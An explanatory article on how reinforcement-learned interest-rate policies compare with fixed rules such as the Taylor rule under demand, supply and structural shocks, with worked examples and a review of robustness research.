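# Reinforcement-learned economic policies and fixed rules such as the Taylor rule under shocks

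## The Taylor rule, learned policies and kinds of shock

A central bank steers inflation and employment mainly through one short-term interest rate, and economists have long argued about how far it should set that rate by formula. The best-known formula is the Taylor rule, which the Stanford economist John Taylor published in 1993. It is a fixed rule, which means that an economist writes it down in advance, with constant coefficients, to map observed conditions to a decision. More recently, researchers have developed an alternative using reinforcement learning. A computer program repeatedly sets the interest rate in a simulated economy, and the researchers score the results and adjust the program to improve its scores. This produces a learned policy, which also maps conditions to decisions but gets its parameters from training. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using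 reinforcement learning*, believed they were the first to apply the neural-network form of the method to optimal monetary policy. Other researchers have trained tax policies for simulated governments and liquidity policies for simulated banks.

A learned policy is useful if it can keep inflation and output near their targets after shocks that a fixed rule handles badly, such as a jump in the oil price, a stock market crash or a pandemic that closes shops. Whether it can may depend on where it is tested, because a policy that does best in the economy it was designed for may do poorly in a different one. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland say a good simple rule should come close to the best achievable result in any particular model of the economy and also hold up across models.

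Research on fixed rules gives some reason for caution about learned policies. *Targeted Taylor rules* (Hofmann, Manea and Mojon, 2024) reports a central conclusion of that research, that simple rules are generally more robust than policies fully optimised for one model. A learned policy is likewise optimised for one simulator. But the conclusion rests on older optimisation methods, so learned policies still need to be tested separately.

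### Targets, gaps and the loss

The policy rate is the interest rate that the central bank controls. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which stayed between 3.5 and 3.75 percent throughout the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026). Borrowers care about the real rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* explains that a higher real rate makes borrowing for consumption or investment more expensive, so spending slows, and companies with slower sales raise their prices less quickly.

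The central bank uses three reference points to judge whether its rate is high or low for the circumstances. The inflation target is 2 percent in the United States. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output differs from potential output, so a negative gap means idle workers and machines. The natural rate is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists have to estimate potential output and the natural rate because neither can be observed directly.

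To compare policies, researchers need a single number for how badly things went. The usual choice is a quadratic loss. With equal weights, as Hinterlang and Tänzer have it, the loss in one quarter is

Loss = 0.5(π − π*)² + 0.5y²

where π is inflation, π* the inflation target and y the output gap. Because of the squares, an overshoot costs as much as an undershoot, and a miss of three points costs nine times as much as a miss of one.

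Which policy is best depends on the chosen weights. Hinterlang and Tänzer note that a central bank that cared equally about inflation and unemployment would put a weight of 0.125 on the output gap, since unemployment moves about half as much as output. They kept 0.5, citing evidence that weighting the output gap nearly as much as inflation improves social welfare.

### Taylor's formula and its variants

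The rule in Taylor (1993), *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, rearranged into general symbols, is

i = r* + π* + 1.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here i is the policy rate, r* the natural rate and π the inflation rate over the previous four quarters. Taylor set r* and π* at 2 percent each, so the policy rate is 4 percent when the economy is on target.

Suppose that inflation is 5 percent and output is 2 percent below potential. The formula gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2), which is 7.5 percent. The real rate, after subtracting inflation, is 2.5 percent. That is half a point above the natural rate, so policy mildly restrains the economy even though output is already weak. The coefficient of 1.5 matters because it is greater than 1, which means the central bank raises its rate by more than inflation rises, and the real rate goes up. If it raised its rate by only as much as inflation rose, the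 real rate would not change, and if it raised it by less, the real rate would fall and add to inflation.

Taylor chose round numbers for these coefficients to represent the kind of rule that had done well in simulations with several multi-country models. He did not derive them as an optimum, and he noted that researchers had not agreed on their size. He was surprised by how closely the formula tracked Federal Reserve policy from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the bank eased after the stock-market crash. A close fit does not show that a central bank set the right policy, and the fit has not lasted. *Taylor Rule*, a Kansas City Fed publication, finds that the formula generally fits the years 1987 to 2006 but generally fits poorly in the early 1980s and since the early 2000s.

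Taylor did not want anyone to follow the formula mechanically. He thought a central bank needs judgement to tell a temporary rise in prices from a lasting one, and to deal with special cases such as the 1987 crash. Federal Reserve policymakers still work this way, routinely consulting several rules without binding themselves to any. In the first quarter of 2026, those rules gave rates a little above the actual range. A simulated central bank that obeys the formula every quarter is therefore stricter than any real one, and a learned policy that outperforms it has outperformed the formula applied without judgement.

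Economists have proposed many variants. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* sets out the balanced-approach rule, which doubles the response to the output gap, and the inertial rule, which each quarter moves the rate only 15 percent of the way from its last value to the balanced-approach value. Hinterlang and Tänzer add an inflation-tilting rule, with a response of 2 to inflation. Applied to the case above, these formulas give very different rates:

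| Rule | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Policy rate when π = 5 and y = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (1993) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Balanced-approach | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.5% |
| Inflation-tilting | 2.0 | 0.5 | 9.0% |
| Inertial | 1.5, reached gradually | 1.0, reached gradually | 4.4%, if last quarter's rate was 4% |

Because the spread is more than four points, beating Taylor's 1993 rule is weak evidence of how a learned policy would perform against the best fixed rule for the same economy.

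### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning replaces the economist's choice of coefficients with trial and error. Its vocabulary is easiest to follow in a concrete example, here the set-up used by Hinterlang and Tänzer.

Their simulator consists of two equations, one for inflation and one for the output gap, estimated on United States data from 1987 to 2007. At the start of each simulated quarter, the program receives the *state*, which is the current inflation rate and output gap (in one version, last quarter's values as well). It then takes an *action* by setting the interest rate. The *policy* is the mapping from state to action, which training changes. The simulator adds random shocks and computes the next quarter's inflation and output gap, and the program receives a *reward* equal to the negative of the loss. During training, a miss of more than two percentage points brings a much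 heavier penalty. A full run is an *episode*, which here lasts at most 50 quarters and stops early once inflation and the output gap are both within 0.3 points of target.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) have the program choose a change in the interest rate each quarter, whereas Hinterlang and Tänzer have it choose the level.

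Interest rates act with a delay, so a rise that hurts output now may prevent inflation next year. The reward for a single quarter is therefore a poor guide, and the program is trained to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. Hinterlang and Tänzer multiply by 0.99 for each quarter of delay, so a loss ten years away counts about two thirds as much as the same loss today. The *value* of an action in a given state is the expected discounted sum if the program takes that action and follows its policy from then on. Training alternates between estimating these values from experience and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values.

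During training, the program adds a random amount to the interest rate it would otherwise set and learns from the results. This is called *exploration*, and without it the program would never find a policy better than its current one.

Engineers describe Hinterlang and Tänzer's algorithm as "model-free", which can mislead, because everything it learns comes from the two equations even though it is not given them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that the two fields use the word "model" differently. Economists mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium, while reinforcement-learning researchers mean a law that gives the probability of the next state, together with a reward. The simulator used here meets the second definition but contains no households or companies with beliefs.

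Rawat also finds that classical methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning when they can compute the optimal policy exactly. The standard example is an economy with linear equations and a quadratic loss. Reinforcement learning is more attractive for problems that are harder for classical methods, such as those with nonlinear relationships, many variables, or a constraint like the zero lower bound, the floor at or near zero below which the central bank cannot set its rate.

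Some of Hinterlang and Tänzer's learned policies are neural networks, functions with many adjustable weights that can represent nonlinear responses. Others are linear in inflation and the output gap above the zero lower bound, like the Taylor rule, and differ from it only in how their coefficients were obtained.

### Learned does not mean still learning

Hinterlang and Tänzer trained their policy over 500 episodes, each of which produced a slightly different version. They kept the version with the best reward in the economy's long-run resting state and held its parameters constant in every test. Most experiments of this kind also freeze the policy. Once frozen, a policy is as rigid as the Taylor rule. It can set a different rate only when its inputs change, and its parameters stay the same even if the economy starts to work differently.

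A continually updated policy would keep adjusting its parameters after deployment, and in principle it could adapt to a changed economy, but a real economy produces data too slowly. Five hundred episodes of up to 50 quarters each come to as many as 25,000 quarters, which would take 6,250 years to observe. Exploration is also harder to justify when the random interest rates affect real borrowers.

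Another, older objection comes from Taylor's argument about rules in general. He argued that a central bank gains credibility from a rule only if it keeps to it for at least several years, and that economists cannot evaluate a rule that constantly changes. A continually updated policy therefore loses some credibility and is harder to evaluate, though these losses might be small if it changed slowly.

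### Demand shocks and supply shocks

Economists usually sort shocks by their effects on inflation and output. A demand shock is a change in how much people, companies or governments want to spend, and it moves inflation and output in the same direction. A supply shock is a change in production costs or in how much the economy can produce, and it moves them in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026) gives a current example of supply shocks. Tariffs pushed up the prices of some consumer goods in the United States in 2025, and inflation rose further in March 2026 as energy prices surged after the start of the conflict in the Middle East.

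The distinction matters because the central bank has one interest rate and two targets. Suppose a spending boom leaves inflation at 5 percent and output 2 percent above potential, and assume for simplicity that a given rise in the interest rate lowers both by one point. That rise reduces the quadratic loss from 6.5 to 2.5, and further rises would reduce it more. If a supply shock instead leaves inflation at 5 percent and output 2 percent below potential, the same rise brings inflation to 4 percent and the output gap to −3, and the loss stays at 6.5. Tightening half as much gives the lowest possible loss, 6.25. Every policy therefore leaves a large loss after a supply shock, and the central bank has to choose which target to miss by more.

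The Taylor rule has no input for the kind of shock. It sets a rate of 9.5 percent in the boom and 7.5 percent after the supply shock only because the output gap differs. Hinterlang and Tänzer's program has the same limitation, since its inputs include inflation and the output gap but not what moved them. Real central banks appear to distinguish more sharply between kinds of shock. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that since Paul Volcker's chairmanship the Federal Reserve has reacted almost four times as strongly to demand-driven inflation as to supply-driven inflation.

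In their theoretical model, such a policy improves welfare as long as inflation expectations stay anchored near the target. They add that if a long supply shock unanchored those expectations, the best response to the shock would probably be stronger.

### Four kinds of shock for a trained policy

Shocks can also be classified by how they relate to the policy's training distribution, which is the range and frequency of starting conditions, shocks and economic relationships in the simulator. This second classification matters more for robustness.

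**Ordinary draws** come from the middle of that distribution. The exact shock is new, but the policy was trained on thousands like it. Taylor tested fixed rules in a similar way, comparing his candidates under a distribution of shocks that he had estimated from data. Good results under ordinary draws answer only the first of the two questions, about the economy for which the policy was designed.

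**Rare large draws** leave the economy's relationships intact but push it into states that training seldom or never reached. Inflation in Hinterlang and Tänzer's data peaks at 4.2 percent, so the 5 percent in the examples above is already outside the data's range. Beyond that range, a linear formula keeps the same slope, while a neural network's response depends on whatever shape it acquired in training, with few or no rewards from those states to correct it.

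**Structural change** alters the relationships within the economy. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) simulates economies that receive only demand shocks, and measures welfare by how far output strays from its long-run level. When households have full information and rational expectations, a stronger interest-rate response to these shocks always improves welfare. When households instead learn about the economy in a simpler way, too strong a response raises rates so much that output contracts. A central bank that tuned its rule to the first economy could therefore destabilise the second.

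According to the Lucas critique, a change in policy can itself shift the relationships estimated under the old policy, because people adjust to the new one. Hinterlang and Tänzer keep their equations the same under every policy. They argue that the resulting error should be small because they compare policies within a period when the Federal Reserve was already in effect targeting inflation. That is plausible for modest changes to a rule's coefficients, but less so for a policy that behaves very differently from the historical one.

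**Errors in measured data** distort the central bank's view of the economy without changing the economy itself. Statistical agencies revise early output figures, sometimes years later, and the output gap depends on an estimate of potential output that may be wrong. In the worked case, if the true gap is zero but the central bank believes it is −2, the Taylor rule gives a rate of 7.5 percent instead of 8.5. The balanced-approach rule has a larger coefficient on the gap, so its rate is two points too low. An error in the estimated natural rate changes the rate given by either rule by the same amount as the error.

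Some fixed rules don't require estimates of the natural rate or potential output. The first-difference rule, for example, starts from last quarter's interest rate and adjusts it for inflation and the growth of output. According to the Federal Reserve, inflation and employment typically vary more under this rule than under the Taylor rule, unless the estimates that the Taylor rule relies on are seriously wrong. Hinterlang and Tänzer trained their program on simulated values of inflation and the output gap that contained no measurement error, so its training did not reward caution about the data.

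## When fixed rules fail under shocks and when they hold

A fixed rule can miss its targets because of bad data, but also because an economist may choose the wrong coefficients, the policy rate may hit the zero lower bound, or the economy may respond differently in a boom than in a slump. Better coefficients, which either training or an economist might find, would fix some of these failures, but others would affect any policy.

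### Too weak a response to inflation

Taylor's coefficient of 1.5 satisfies the *Taylor principle*, that the policy rate must rise by more than inflation. If the rule's coefficient on inflation is φ, each extra point of inflation raises the real rate by φ − 1 points. If inflation goes from 2 to 5 percent while output stays at potential, Taylor's coefficient raises the real rate from 2 to 3.5 percent. With a coefficient of 0.8, the policy rate still rises from 4 to 6.4 percent, but the real rate falls from 2 to 1.4 percent, so borrowing gets cheaper in real terms even though inflation has risen.

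What happens next depends on how people form expectations. Take a simple economy in which people look only at the past, and in which next year's inflation equals this year's minus 0.4 times the gap between the real rate and the natural rate. Then

π(next year) − π* = [1 − 0.4(φ − 1)] × (π − π*)

When φ is 1.5, the bracket is 0.8, and a three-point overshoot shrinks to 0.3 points after ten years. When φ is 0.8, the bracket is 1.08, and the same overshoot grows to about 6.5 points.

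If people look ahead, a weak response causes a different problem. If households come to expect higher inflation for no good reason, the real rate falls, they spend more, and prices rise, confirming the expectation. Many paths of inflation are then possible in the same economy, and the rule does not select the one that returns to the target.

This failure is easy to avoid. An economist can choose a coefficient well above 1, and training would move the coefficient away from 0.8 because inflation diverges in the simulator at that value.

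### The floor under interest rates

In a deep slump with inflation at 0 and output 6 percent below potential, and with the natural rate and the inflation target both at 2 percent, the Taylor rule gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−6), which is −2 percent. If the central bank can't go below zero, its rate is two points higher than the rule prescribes. The balanced-approach rule gives −5 percent, so the difference is five points.

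When the policy rate is at its floor of zero, the Taylor principle also stops working. If inflation falls by another point, the policy rate stays at zero and the real rate rises by a point, as it would under a rule that didn't respond to inflation.

Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2001), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, showed that the floor has a stranger consequence. Inflation can stay constant in the long run only if the real rate equals the natural rate, so the policy rate has to equal 2 + π. With output at potential, the Taylor rule meets this condition twice:

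| Inflation | Policy rate under the Taylor rule with a floor at zero | Policy rate that would keep inflation constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 0% | 1% | 2% |
| −1% | 0% | 1% |
| −2% | 0% | 0% |
| −3% | 0% | −1% |

The two columns agree at the target and again at inflation of −2 percent. The Taylor principle makes the second match unavoidable. As inflation falls below the target, a rule that obeys the principle cuts the rate faster than inflation falls, until the rate reaches zero and can fall no further. The other column keeps falling until the two match again.

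At −2 percent inflation, the real rate is 2 percent, output can be at potential, and no term in the formula pushes inflation back up. Benhabib and his co-authors found that when people foresee the future perfectly, an economy can start very close to the target and still drift to this second resting point. In the backward-looking economy from the previous example, inflation recovers if it is just above −2 percent, because the real rate is below the natural rate. If inflation is just below −2 percent, the real rate is too high and prices fall faster and faster. In both cases, a rule that works well near the target can fail after a big enough shock, and a researcher who tests it only near the target won't see that failure.

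How often interest rates hit the zero floor depends on the policy rule. In *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025) estimated that the rule that maximises household welfare in a standard model of the United States economy would take the policy rate to zero in about 9 percent of quarters, compared with about 3 percent for a rule fitted to the Federal Reserve's past behaviour. Both estimates are probably too low because they come from a normal approximation that leaves out the extra slump the floor would cause.

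A learned policy faces the same floor on interest rates. It could gain only by acting differently before the rate reaches it, or by keeping the rate low for longer afterwards, which some fixed rules also do.

### Wrong estimates of the natural rate and the output gap

If an error in the estimated natural rate lasts, inflation can miss its target by more than the size of the error. Suppose the central bank targets 2 percent inflation and estimates the natural rate at 2 percent when it is really 1 percent. In the long run the real rate has to equal the true natural rate, so inflation moves until the formula delivers a real rate of 1 percent. This happens at zero inflation, where the formula gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 × (−2) = 1, so inflation stays two points below target. The miss equals the error divided by φ − 1, so a stronger response to inflation makes it smaller.

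A lasting error in the estimated output gap works in the same way. If the central bank thinks output is 4 percent below potential when it is actually at potential, the Taylor rule sets the rate two points too low and inflation settles four points above target. Under the balanced-approach rule, inflation settles eight points above target.

Errors in gap estimates may have caused a similar problem in the 1970s. According to Gerberding, Seitz and Worms (2012) in *Interest Rate Rules and Money as an Indicator Variable*, the economist Athanasios Orphanides found that a Taylor rule using the estimates policymakers had at the time tracks the Federal Reserve's policy of that decade quite closely. Following the rule would therefore not have helped the bank avoid its mistakes. If Orphanides is right, the decade's inflation came largely from the gap estimates rather than from the Federal Reserve violating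 the Taylor principle, which is the familiar explanation. In the four-point example above, raising φ from 1.5 to 2 would only have cut the overshoot to two points.

First-difference rules are one remedy because they don't use the natural rate, so an error in estimating it cannot cause policy to miss its target permanently. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) recommended them after finding that a central bank loses more by underestimating the errors in its estimates of natural rates than by overestimating them.

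Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, seems to have followed a rule of this sort without intending to. From 1975 to 1998 it announced annual targets for growth in the money supply. Gerberding and colleagues derived the interest rates such a target implies from the demand for money, which rises with prices and income and falls with the interest rate. To keep money growth on target, the bank has to change its interest rate according to how far inflation is from its assumed norm and how far output growth is from the growth of potential output. The level of the output gap does not enter the rule. Their rule describes Bundesbank policy from 1979 to 1998 well, with either real-time or revised data.

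A constant error cancels when a rule uses growth, so a central bank that puts the output gap four points too low every quarter still gets the change in the gap right. But estimates of potential growth can also go badly wrong. Tetlow's *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (2010) studied 46 successive versions, from July 1996 to October 2007, of FRB/US, the main model that Federal Reserve staff used for forecasting and policy analysis. In the 1996 version, potential output in the business sector grew by about 2 percent a year. By January 2001 the staff put its growth above 5 percent for some dates, and they later revised it down. Estimates of the output gap moved less, differing by roughly 1.5 points across the versions that Tetlow compared, which changes the Taylor rule's rate by 0.75 points. A rule based on output growth relative to potential would have been safer in the 1970s,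 on Orphanides' account, but it's much less clear that it would have been safer in the late 1990s.

### Constant coefficients in a nonlinear economy

The Taylor rule raises the rate by half a point for each point of output gap, whether the gap goes from −4 to −3 or from 3 to 4. That is reasonable if the economy is linear, but less so if extra demand mostly raises prices once workers and machines are busy. Suppose each point of output above potential adds 0.3 points to inflation up to a gap of 2, and 0.9 points beyond that. A gap of 4 then adds 2.4 points, twice the 1.2 points that a constant 0.3 would imply. The rule responds to the extra inflation only after it appears.

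*Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* compares rules in a moderately nonlinear model with a drifting NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation neither rises nor falls. Conventional Taylor rules, which do well in linear models, performed very poorly in this one, partly because they implicitly use past inflation to calculate the real interest rate. When inflation is accelerating, this makes policy look tighter than it is. They did worst when the central bank misjudged the NAIRU in the same direction quarter after quarter.

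Rules with a lot of interest-rate smoothing, which keep the rate close to last quarter's, also performed very poorly. First-difference rules, the usual remedy for mismeasured natural rates, smooth a great deal, so a central bank that uses them to protect against mismeasurement may be more exposed to another kind of error.

Hinterlang and Tänzer also measured the Taylor rule's losses in an economy represented by a neural network, to allow for nonlinearity. A nonlinear economy does not always require a learned policy, because an economist who knows how it overheats can write a formula that responds more steeply when output is above potential. Training helps most when nobody knows in advance what shape the response should take.

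### Simple rules in several models

Since nobody knows which model of the economy is right, economists also test rules designed in one model by running them in others. Levin, Wieland and Williams did this with four models of the United States in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1998). The smallest, by Fuhrer and Moore, describes all spending with a single equation. A second small model, by Orphanides and Wieland, separates consumption, investment and other kinds of spending. The two large ones are Taylor's multi-country model and a version of the Federal Reserve staff's model. In all four, people have rational expectations, meaning they understand the model economy, including the central bank's rule, and forecast accordingly.

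Most of the rules had this form:

i = ρi₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(r* + π) + α(π − π*) + βy

i₋₁ is last quarter's interest rate. If ρ is 0 and both α and β are 0.5, the formula is the Taylor rule. If ρ is 1, the natural rate drops out and the formula becomes a first-difference rule, though it still uses the level of the output gap.

For each model, Levin and colleagues searched for the coefficients that minimised a weighted sum of the variances of inflation and output. They also capped how much the interest rate could change from one quarter to the next. Without a cap, very aggressive rules stabilise the economy further, but interest rates swing sharply and often have to go below zero.

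The best value of ρ was between 0.84 and 1.1 in every model, so the best simple rules were first-difference rules or close to them. They did much better than rules like Taylor's. In the Federal Reserve model, switching from a rule with ρ = 0 to a first-difference rule could cut the standard deviation of output by a percentage point.

The main reason is that spending in these models depends on long-term interest rates, which reflect the short-term rates people expect. Under a first-difference rule, people expect any rise to last, so a small rise in the policy rate moves long-term rates a lot. Levin and colleagues checked this by making spending in the Fuhrer–Moore model depend on the current short-term rate instead. The best values of ρ fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.56–0.8.

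When two first-difference rules designed in the Federal Reserve model were run in the other three models, both came close to the best that any rule of the same form could achieve. The loss was somewhat larger in the Fuhrer–Moore model, where the best ρ is below 1.

More complicated rules performed only slightly better than simple ones, even in the models they were designed for. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, a rule with eight coefficients did almost no better than one with three. In the Orphanides–Wieland model, a rule with twelve coefficients, including separate responses to consumption and investment, did visibly but only modestly better. When Levin and colleagues tested the complicated rules from the Orphanides–Wieland model in the other models, the rules stayed fairly close to the best simple ones in two models and did much worse in Taylor's. They write in their abstract that complicated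 rules typically perform poorly in other models, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

The extra coefficients probably cause the failure because they fit the timing of one particular economy. In the Orphanides–Wieland model, a rise in spending builds momentum, while in Taylor's model it builds almost none and the output gap closes quickly. A rule with many coefficients can exploit the momentum in the first model, but in Taylor's model it then responds to momentum that is mostly absent. A neural network has far more than twelve coefficients, so learned policies face the same danger, at least when researchers train them in a single simulator.

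Rules with few coefficients were not always robust, however. Levin and colleagues also tested two three-coefficient rules that were optimal in a small model by Rotemberg and Woodford. These rules set ρ at about 1.3 and barely respond to output, and they did relatively poorly in all four models.

The four models are also all linear or nearly so, and people in them understand and believe the central bank's rule, which a first-difference rule depends on. *Monetary Policy Rules*, a wider comparison that Taylor edited in 1999, reports tests of five rules in nine models. Two of the rules were Taylor's original and the balanced-approach version, and the other three put a weight of 1 or more on last quarter's interest rate. In some models without forward-looking expectations, those three rules made the economy unstable. Taylor's original rule was rarely the best, but it avoided this instability.

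Taylor and Williams (2010) reviewed this literature in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy* and favoured simple rules, as Hofmann and colleagues do. Deák and colleagues describe the same consensus that an optimised simple rule performs nearly as well as the optimal policy when the model is right, but the optimal policy can perform very badly when the model is wrong.

Tetlow's results are less reassuring. He tested eight kinds of simple rule in the FRB/US versions that the staff actually used, rather than in research models. The rules included Taylor's with optimised coefficients, rules that ignore the output gap, rules that respond to growth in the dollar value of output, and rules that respond to wages instead of prices. The best coefficients differed substantially from one version to the next. Many rules that earlier studies had found robust would not have stabilised the economy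 adequately, although some did relatively well. All 46 versions belong to one model family at one institution, over little more than eleven years, so they probably differ less from one another than rival models do.

### One rule for several imperfect models

An economist can design a rule using several models, rather than designing it in one and hoping that it works in others. Deák and colleagues did this with three dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which economists build from the decisions of households and companies. The first, by Smets and Wouters, has no financial frictions. The second adds a limit on how much households will lend to banks, and the third adds the risk that companies default on bank loans.

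They looked for a single rule that maximises a weighted average of household welfare across the models. They also averaged welfare over 500 draws of each model's uncertain parameters. They chose the weights based on how well the models' combined forecasts matched United States data up to eight quarters ahead. Smets and Wouters' model got 63 percent, the household-lending model 37 percent and the default model zero. Bayesian model averaging, a more standard method, assumes that one of the models is true and weights them by how well they fit past data. It put over 99 percent on the household-lending model, so the rule would have been chosen almost entirely for that model.

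The table compares the resulting coefficients with those of the rules designed for one model each. The third column shows the total effect of a lasting one-point rise in inflation, which is the first-quarter response divided by one minus the weight on last quarter's rate.

| Rule designed for | Weight on last quarter's rate | First-quarter response to inflation | Long-run response to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
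| Smets–Wouters model | 0.00 | 8.37 | 8.4 |
| Household-lending model | 0.71 | 1.18 | 4.0 |
| Default model | 0.83 | 2.86 | 17.2 |
| All models, weighted | 0.77 | 1.94 | 8.4 |

Deák and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined rule shows attenuation, meaning weaker responses. This is true of its first-quarter response compared with two of the three single-model rules, but that response is stronger than the household-lending rule's. The combined rule responds more slowly than the Smets–Wouters rule, but its long-run response is the same.

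The combined rule helps when the central bank would otherwise have picked the wrong model. Using the Smets–Wouters rule in the household-lending economy lowers household welfare by the equivalent of 0.137 percent of consumption every year, about a third of the loss from all economic fluctuations in that model. With the combined rule, the loss relative to the best rule for each economy is never more than 0.014 percent. Deák and colleagues prefer this weighting to worst-case control, which assumes that a hostile opponent chooses the shocks, because central banks know something about which models forecast well.

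They also describe the combined rule as very nearly a *price-level rule*, which sets the interest rate according to how far prices are from a path that rises at the target inflation rate. A first-difference rule that responds only to inflation becomes a price-level rule because each quarter's deviation from the inflation target changes the interest rate. The interest rate therefore reflects the sum of all past deviations, which is how far the price level is from its path. The central bank then has to follow a period of high inflation with one of low inflation, and people who expect this will raise their prices less in the first place.

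"Very nearly" is somewhat overstated, since with a weight of 0.77 only about a third of a response remains after a year. But an exact price-level rule also did well, with an average gain over the Federal Reserve's estimated past behaviour of 0.056 percent of consumption, compared with 0.068 for the combined rule. Getting the price-level rule's one coefficient somewhat wrong did little harm.

An inertial Taylor rule that Deák and colleagues tested without optimising it did much worse. It put a weight of 0.85 on last quarter's rate and had long-run responses of 1.5 to inflation and 0.5 to output. Although this rule satisfies the Taylor principle, it brought the household-lending economy close to instability and caused a welfare loss equivalent to up to 30 percent of consumption. The size of that loss is somewhat doubtful, because the models use quarterly interest rates, for which Taylor's annual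 response of 0.5 to output becomes 0.125, and Deák and colleagues appear to have used 0.5 unchanged. If so, the rule they tested responded to output four times as strongly as Taylor's, and they found that welfare in the models with financial frictions is especially sensitive to this coefficient.

Price-level rules can require years of low inflation after a shock, a drawback that these averages don't show. Three years of 5 percent inflation leave prices about 9 percent above a path that rises by 2 percent a year. To return to that path, the central bank would have to hold inflation at 1 percent for roughly nine years, even if the cause was an oil shock that had long passed. The expected benefit also depends on people believing that the central bank will do this. Deák and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies on rational expectations and a credible commitment.

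### The inflation of 2021–2023

After the pandemic, central banks' interest rates differed sharply from those the rules prescribed. By late 2021, US inflation had passed 5 percent on the Federal Reserve's target measure. With inflation at 5 percent and output at potential, Taylor's 1993 formula gives a rate of 8.5 percent, or 7 percent with a natural rate of 0.5 percent, which was closer to estimates at the time. The inertial rule, starting from a rate near zero, gives only about 1.3 percent in its first quarter. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent by July 2023. The European Central Bank began raising rates in July 2022 and had taken its deposit rate from −0.5 to 4 percent by September 2023.

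All of these formulas would have started raising rates earlier, but the episode can't show whether they would have done better, because nobody observed the same economy under the rule. The 8.5 percent figure comes from inflation that occurred while rates were near zero. If the Federal Reserve had followed the formula from the start of 2021, inflation and output would have been different, so the formula would have given different rates.

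Energy prices and parts shortages raised costs while government payments raised demand, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed to inflation. Higher interest rates in 2021 would mainly have reduced the inflation that came from demand. By the end of 2023, inflation in the United States was below 3 percent and unemployment was still under 4 percent. The late but rapid rate increases may have brought inflation down, or it may have fallen because the shortages ended while inflation expectations stayed anchored.

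Even the length of the delay is uncertain. US mortgage rates began to rise before March 2022, while the policy rate was still near zero, because lenders expected the central bank to raise it.

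## How robustness is measured

Researchers can't rerun a past year with a different interest rate, so they compare policies in simulators, where they can repeat the same shocks under each policy. Which policy counts as more robust depends on which economies they simulate and how they add up the losses.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often call a learning method robust after testing it against only a few changes. They want researchers to specify which part of the simulator changed and when, and to claim robustness only to the changes tested. One of their examples is a benchmark in which a program controls a simulated running robot. Random errors in the program's observations cut its score by 84 percent, while errors with the same standard deviation in the robot's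 movements cut it by 34 percent. The two disturbances may not be equally severe, but the difference suggests that a monetary policy that copes with large shocks may still do badly when the output gap is mismeasured.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is to run the trained policy in its training simulator with new random shocks. If the policy performs badly, either training went wrong or the policy fits only the shocks used in training. Good performance on this test is not evidence that the policy would work in a different economy.

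A harder test keeps the equations but makes the shocks larger or more persistent. Economists usually describe persistence with

uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where u is the shock's size this quarter, e a new random disturbance and ρ the share of last quarter's shock that remains. Half of a disturbance is gone after one quarter if ρ is 0.5, but only after more than three years if ρ is 0.95. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.95 also makes the typical size of u almost three times as large, so a researcher who wants to test persistence alone has to shrink e to compensate.

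If the economy and the policies are all linear, testing with larger shocks reveals very little. A shock twice as large produces deviations twice as large and a loss four times as large under every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Larger shocks become informative when the interest rate can hit the zero floor, when inflation responds more steeply in a boom, or when the policy is a neural network. The test also needs several sizes of shock, because the gap between policies can change with the size. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement-learning methods on simulated robots and vehicles, scoring them on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results. Methods designed for robustness beat standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of disturbance, but by only 5.1 at the harshest.

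The third test changes the model's parameters, such as how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. Wieles, Kwakkel and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario discovery to address deep uncertainty in monetary policy*, drew 15,000 combinations of parameter values for a small DSGE model hit by a supply shock, and ran five versions of the Taylor rule in each. Inflation deviated most when companies rarely changed their prices and the shock was persistent. Varying all the values at once, as they did, is a stricter test than varying one at a time. Chen and colleagues found that several disturbances together lowered scores more than any one alone, and left both methods they tested this way below half their undisturbed scores.

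Policies chosen as if the estimates were exact can do badly on this test. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) compared two ways of choosing an interest rate path from an SVAR, a linear model in which each variable depends on its own past and on the other variables. The first method treated the estimates as certain, and the second averaged over the values that the data left plausible. In their simulations, the first method's typical shortfall from the best possible path was almost eight times the second's when each rate change came as a surprise, and three times the second's when the central bank announced the path in advance. A program trained on a single set of estimated coefficients also treats them as certain.

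A robustness test covers only the range of values the researcher chose, and that choice can affect which rule looks robust. Onatski and Williams computed robust rules for a small model of the US economy and concluded that the aggressive responses in some earlier robust rules probably came from overemphasising uncertainty about the economy's slow movements.

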